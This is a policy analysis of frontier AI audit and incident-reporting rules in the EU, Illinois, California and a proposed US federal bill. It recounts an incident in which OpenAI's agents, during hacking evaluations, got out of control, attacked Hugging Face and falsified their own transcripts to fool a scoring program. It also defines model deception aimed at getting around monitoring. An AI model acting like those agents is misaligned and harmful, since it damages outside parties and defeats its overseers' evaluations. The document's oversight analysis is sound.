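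Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed it had written to more than 30 companies. The safety inquiry probably involves fewer companies than that. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data. The Commission sent separate requests about security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations to developers of some of the most advanced models. It has not named these developers.

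In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that the requests do not establish that any company broke the law. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under these rules yet, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

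### State laws in the US

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own published framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" doesn't mention staff, but an auditor could argue that assessing internal controls requires talking to the people who operate them.

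Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the next year, as industrial plants in Gujarat could under the old audit system.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and explain what kind of information it removed and why. The state also receives the redacted version, and the act has no procedure for challenging a redaction.

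The act protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the outside auditor, so an engineer who tells the auditor about an ignored alarm would need protection from another law. The dismissals at OpenAI might also discourage her from speaking.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require safety frameworks and incident reports but not audits. The law firm Akerman says that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

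Two other California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Neither had become law by the end of 2025.

#### Why the Hugging Face attack triggered no report under SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Illinois based much of its act on SB 53 and uses essentially the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

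- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

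OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for requiring a report is deception. Goyal and colleagues read the law as covering deception only outside an evaluation, and the attack began inside one. But the law exempts only evaluations designed to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI had designed the exercises to bring out hacking, so one could argue that the exception does not cover the agents' falsifying their own transcripts to fool the scoring program. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the falsification only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company could reasonably have said that small, easily recognised tests of forgery did not.

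The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. The 72-hour deadline would have started only when OpenAI had good reason to believe the incident had happened, and the company took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the bill would probably not have required a report of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others.

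The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The proposed federal law

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but would give auditors an explicit right of access to staff and systems. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the company follows them.

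Several provisions deal with problems that evaluators have had under voluntary agreements. The organisation would have to state in its report any important limit on its access. It would send the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the department received it. The department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. It could also read the unredacted report and decide whether a redaction in the public version was excessive.

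The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further step. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

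As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits, so it could block the Illinois audits before they begin. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. SB 315 already lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also requires independent audits.

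### Whether access should be compulsory

Hatheway argues that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge. She compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under government rules. Drug companies run most of those trials themselves, so the comparison supports compulsory standards more strongly than it supports outside testing.

METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced its *Frontier Risk Report*. An authority with a legal right to return next year, regardless of what it writes, has less reason to soften its findings. A bank, for example, can't send away its examiner after a bad report. Mandatory access also treats competitors equally. Under a voluntary system, a developer that accepts a long audit risks leaks and a delayed release, while a rival that refuses avoids both.

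Developers have objected to the cost. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* attacked the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Hatheway replies that outside scrutiny builds the trust people need before they adopt a technology, and cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey doesn't show that audits would increase trust.

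#### Leaks

Under a compulsory system, a developer can't refuse an evaluator just because it considers that evaluator's security poor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act address much of this concern by letting developers forbid copying and require auditors to read sensitive material on site.

The objection is more serious for the EU, because the Commission can demand model weights. If it kept several companies' models in its own test environments, one break-in could expose them all. It could avoid this risk by testing models on the developers' computers, which the regulation allows. But then it would have to trust that each developer had turned off logging and connected it to the right model.

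#### Box-ticking

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can approve a company whose framework requires very little. SB 315 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds and internal use, but the developer sets the thresholds. A company might also start to treat the legal minimum as a maximum, and give auditors less access than it now gives evaluators voluntarily.

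To prevent box-ticking, the FRONTIER Act requires licensed organisations to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. It defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, so two honest organisations could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the developer could hire the more favourable one. An organisation would have a reason to be strict, because the government would have to revoke its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill removes another reason to be strict by protecting licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

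#### Too few auditors

Evaluators are already short of staff, and several companies will need an Illinois audit in the same year. Accounting firms could do some of the work, such as checking whether the right people approved a release, but few of their staff could tell whether a grader rewards a model for cheating. If there aren't enough evaluators, companies may hire auditors who can check the paperwork but not the models.

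A law can allow time for the auditing profession to grow. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement for the largest developers would start a year after the government licenses the first auditing organisation able to take on a client, and a federal watchdog would report every year on the supply of auditors. Illinois has set a fixed start date, regardless of how many auditors there are.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed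 its deadline, the developer could release the model to the public before the review was finished. This would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking a model indefinitely.
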